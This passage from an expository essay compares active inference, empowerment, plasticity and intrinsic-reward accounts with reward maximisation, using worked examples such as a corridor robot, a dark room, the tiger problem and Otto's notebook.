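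Suppose an agent gives the park a preference of 0.6 and the street 0.4. The park is foggy, so what the agent sees there is as random as a coin toss, while the street is clear. Going to the park has a risk of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ and an ambiguity of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, for a total of 1.20. Going to the street has a risk of $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$ and no ambiguity. The street has the lower total, so the agent favours it although it prefers the park. Da Costa and colleagues compare this bias to the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

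Harutyunyan and colleagues raise the best-known objection to free energy minimisation, which is that an agent that dislikes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an organism expects. An animal that expects to eat and move about will find a dark room increasingly surprising as it gets hungrier. In the formula, this reply depends entirely on risk, and so on the agent's preferences, which play the role that reward plays elsewhere. Ambiguity won't drive the agent out, because in total darkness it knows exactly what it will see. An agent that gives staying in the room a preference of 0.05 faces a risk of $\ln 20$, or about 3, and leaves, while one that gives it 0.95 stays.

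Another reply appeals to curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues show that expected free energy is also bounded by two kinds of value:

$$G(a) \ge -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o|h)\big]}_{\text{extrinsic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[P(s|o,a,h)\,\|\,P(s|a,h)]\big]}_{\text{intrinsic value}}$$

Extrinsic value is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Da Costa and colleagues say that maximising extrinsic value is equivalent to maximising expected reward. Intrinsic value is the information the agent expects to gain about the world. A curious agent has a reason to leave a dark room even if it isn't hungry, because it expects to learn nothing there.

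This changes how an agent behaves. Suppose the tiger in the tiger problem is harmless and both doors lead to the same prize. A reward-maximiser would then stop listening, since each listen has a penalty. For an agent with intrinsic value, the first listen is still worth 0.27 in the units of the formula, so it may go on listening if the penalty is smaller than that.

An instrumentalist can easily rewrite extrinsic value as reward by taking the logarithm of the preference. Intrinsic value is harder, because in a POMDP the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states the agent might be in. If being certain that the tiger is on the left earns nothing extra, and neither does being certain that it is on the right, then being unsure must earn nothing extra either, so no reward of this kind can favour certainty over doubt. The instrumentalist has to let reward depend directly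 on the agent's beliefs, which is possible but fits less well with the idea that the environment supplies the reward.

Conversely, Da Costa and colleagues argue that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions is equivalent to active inference with some choice of predictions and preferences. If each theory can be rewritten in terms of the other, a behaviour's fit with one of them is weak evidence about what drives it. The triviality objection to reward also applies to the preferences in active inference, because an observer can usually find some preferences that fit what an agent does.

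Active inference explains Otto's notebook no better than reward maximisation does. Both formulas condition on the whole history, so an active inference agent, like an ideal planner, has no use for its own notes unless the theory adds forgetting.

### Empowerment and plasticity

An agent's empowerment is its power to influence what it will observe. In its original form, it is

$$\max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n}; O_n)$$

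where $I$ is mutual information and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the next $n$ actions. A light switch that always works gives you 1 bit of empowerment over the light, and a broken one gives you none. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank because it can reach more places. They report that other researchers have used empowerment to explain what might drive an agent in the absence of reward.

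Empowerment gives the corridor robot a reason to slide the cone. Suppose the robot can pass through the dock and is standing on it. If it moves left or right, it sees a plain wall either way, so one action gives it no control over what it sees next. With the cone in cell 2, it sees a cone if it goes left and a plain wall if it goes right. The cone therefore raises its one-step empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. This increase doesn't depend on docking being worth anything or on the robot having a bad memory. An ideal reward-maximiser with perfect memory would leave the cone alone, as would an agent that wanted only new information about its location, but an agent that wanted empowerment might still move it.

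Empowerment explains Otto less well. A pen and a blank page give him a lot of control over what he will later read, which gives him a reason to carry a notebook. But he would have just as much control if he filled it with nonsense.

All three proponents of coherence are also among the researchers who defined plasticity, the opposite influence. An agent's plasticity measures how much its observations affect its actions. Abel and colleagues build on a quantity called directed information:

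$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far help to predict the next action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. Swapping $O$ and $A$ gives a version of empowerment for agents that respond to what they see, though one of the two sums has to start a step later, depending on whether the agent or the environment moves first. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's empowerment, meaning her power to influence Bob's bets, equals Bob's plasticity.

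Empowerment and plasticity also limit each other. For a given agent and environment over the same period, they add up to the mutual information between the full sequences of actions and observations, which can't exceed the information in either sequence. The corridor robot has two actions, so ten steps of action contain at most 10 bits. If its empowerment over those steps is 7 bits, its plasticity is at most 3. Abel and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse learns the most from watching the light at one end of the row, where the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, and learns nothing from it at the other end, where the mouse controls it completely.

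Harutyunyan and colleagues conjecture that spatial action starts a "virtuous cycle" in which an agent's empowerment and plasticity both keep increasing. The limit on their sum doesn't rule this out, but it restricts how it could happen. Both can rise together while their sum is below the maximum, or they can rise alternately. To increase both beyond that, the agent would need more possible actions and observations, as people get when they invent a new tool.

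In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, even a robot that turns whenever it sees a wall, because its actions determine what it will see. Abel and colleagues point out that such an environment may still seem random to an agent that forgets, and suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's internal state instead. Likewise, an agent that follows a fixed deterministic policy has zero empowerment, because its actions depend only on what has already happened. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has to consider the actions it could take rather than the ones it will take.

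Empowerment is easier to turn into a reward than information gain is. Given a model of the environment, one can calculate each state's empowerment and reward the agent accordingly. But empowerment makes a poor sole aim, since a driver who cared only about having a full tank would never leave the petrol station. An instrumentalist can also explain why agents keep their options open without treating this as a separate drive. If you don't know where you will need to go tomorrow, filling the tank tonight raises your expected reward.

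### Intrinsic reward as a reply

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg gave the general form of the instrumentalist's reply in 2010. They argued that an animal's internal reward need not be the same as its evolutionary fitness. Evolution can select whichever internal reward leads a limited learner to the most fitness over its lifetime, and that reward may include curiosity or play. On this view, coherence, information gain and empowerment are candidates for the internal reward, and the outer goal, such as fitness, explains why an agent has them. Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough".

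Much of what Harutyunyan and colleagues want is compatible with the reply. An animal with such a reward tidies for the sake of tidiness, and may keep doing so where tidiness is useless. Reward in the outer sense selected the drive, but isn't the animal's motive. According to the reply, though, the drive can still be reward inside the animal. This is hard to dispute at the moment of choice. Complex numbers have no natural order from smaller to larger, so an agent with complex values still has to compare real numbers when it picks an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues have it maximise the real part.

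Rewriting a principle as reward can lose useful information even if the behaviour stays the same. Abel and Ho note that psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing what an action leads to, for example by moving the water in a maze and seeing whether a rat still goes to the old place. Suppose a robot has learned a single number for "cone in cell 2" that combines the cone's help in docking with a liking for order. If its owner removes the dock, the robot can't tell how much of that number to discard. A robot that stores the two rewards separately can drop the one for docking and keep the one for order. This is a reason to store them separately, but both can still be rewards.

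The formula for coherence also differs from a simple bonus in that it multiplies rather than adds. Going from 60 degrees to perfect alignment adds 3 to the value when the sizes are 2 and 3. If the weight has size 20 instead of 2, it adds 30, and if the weight is 0, it adds nothing. An agent that followed the formula would organise its surroundings more when more was at stake, and not at all when nothing was. This seems sensible, but an agent that organised purely as a means to reward would behave the same way.

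It also affects what to expect from people who choose between memory and reminders. Raising the pay can distinguish a fixed liking for arranging circles from a misjudgement of one's own memory, but not if the liking grows in proportion to the stakes. To detect that kind of liking, experimenters would have to correct people's estimates of their memory first, or remove the need to remember.
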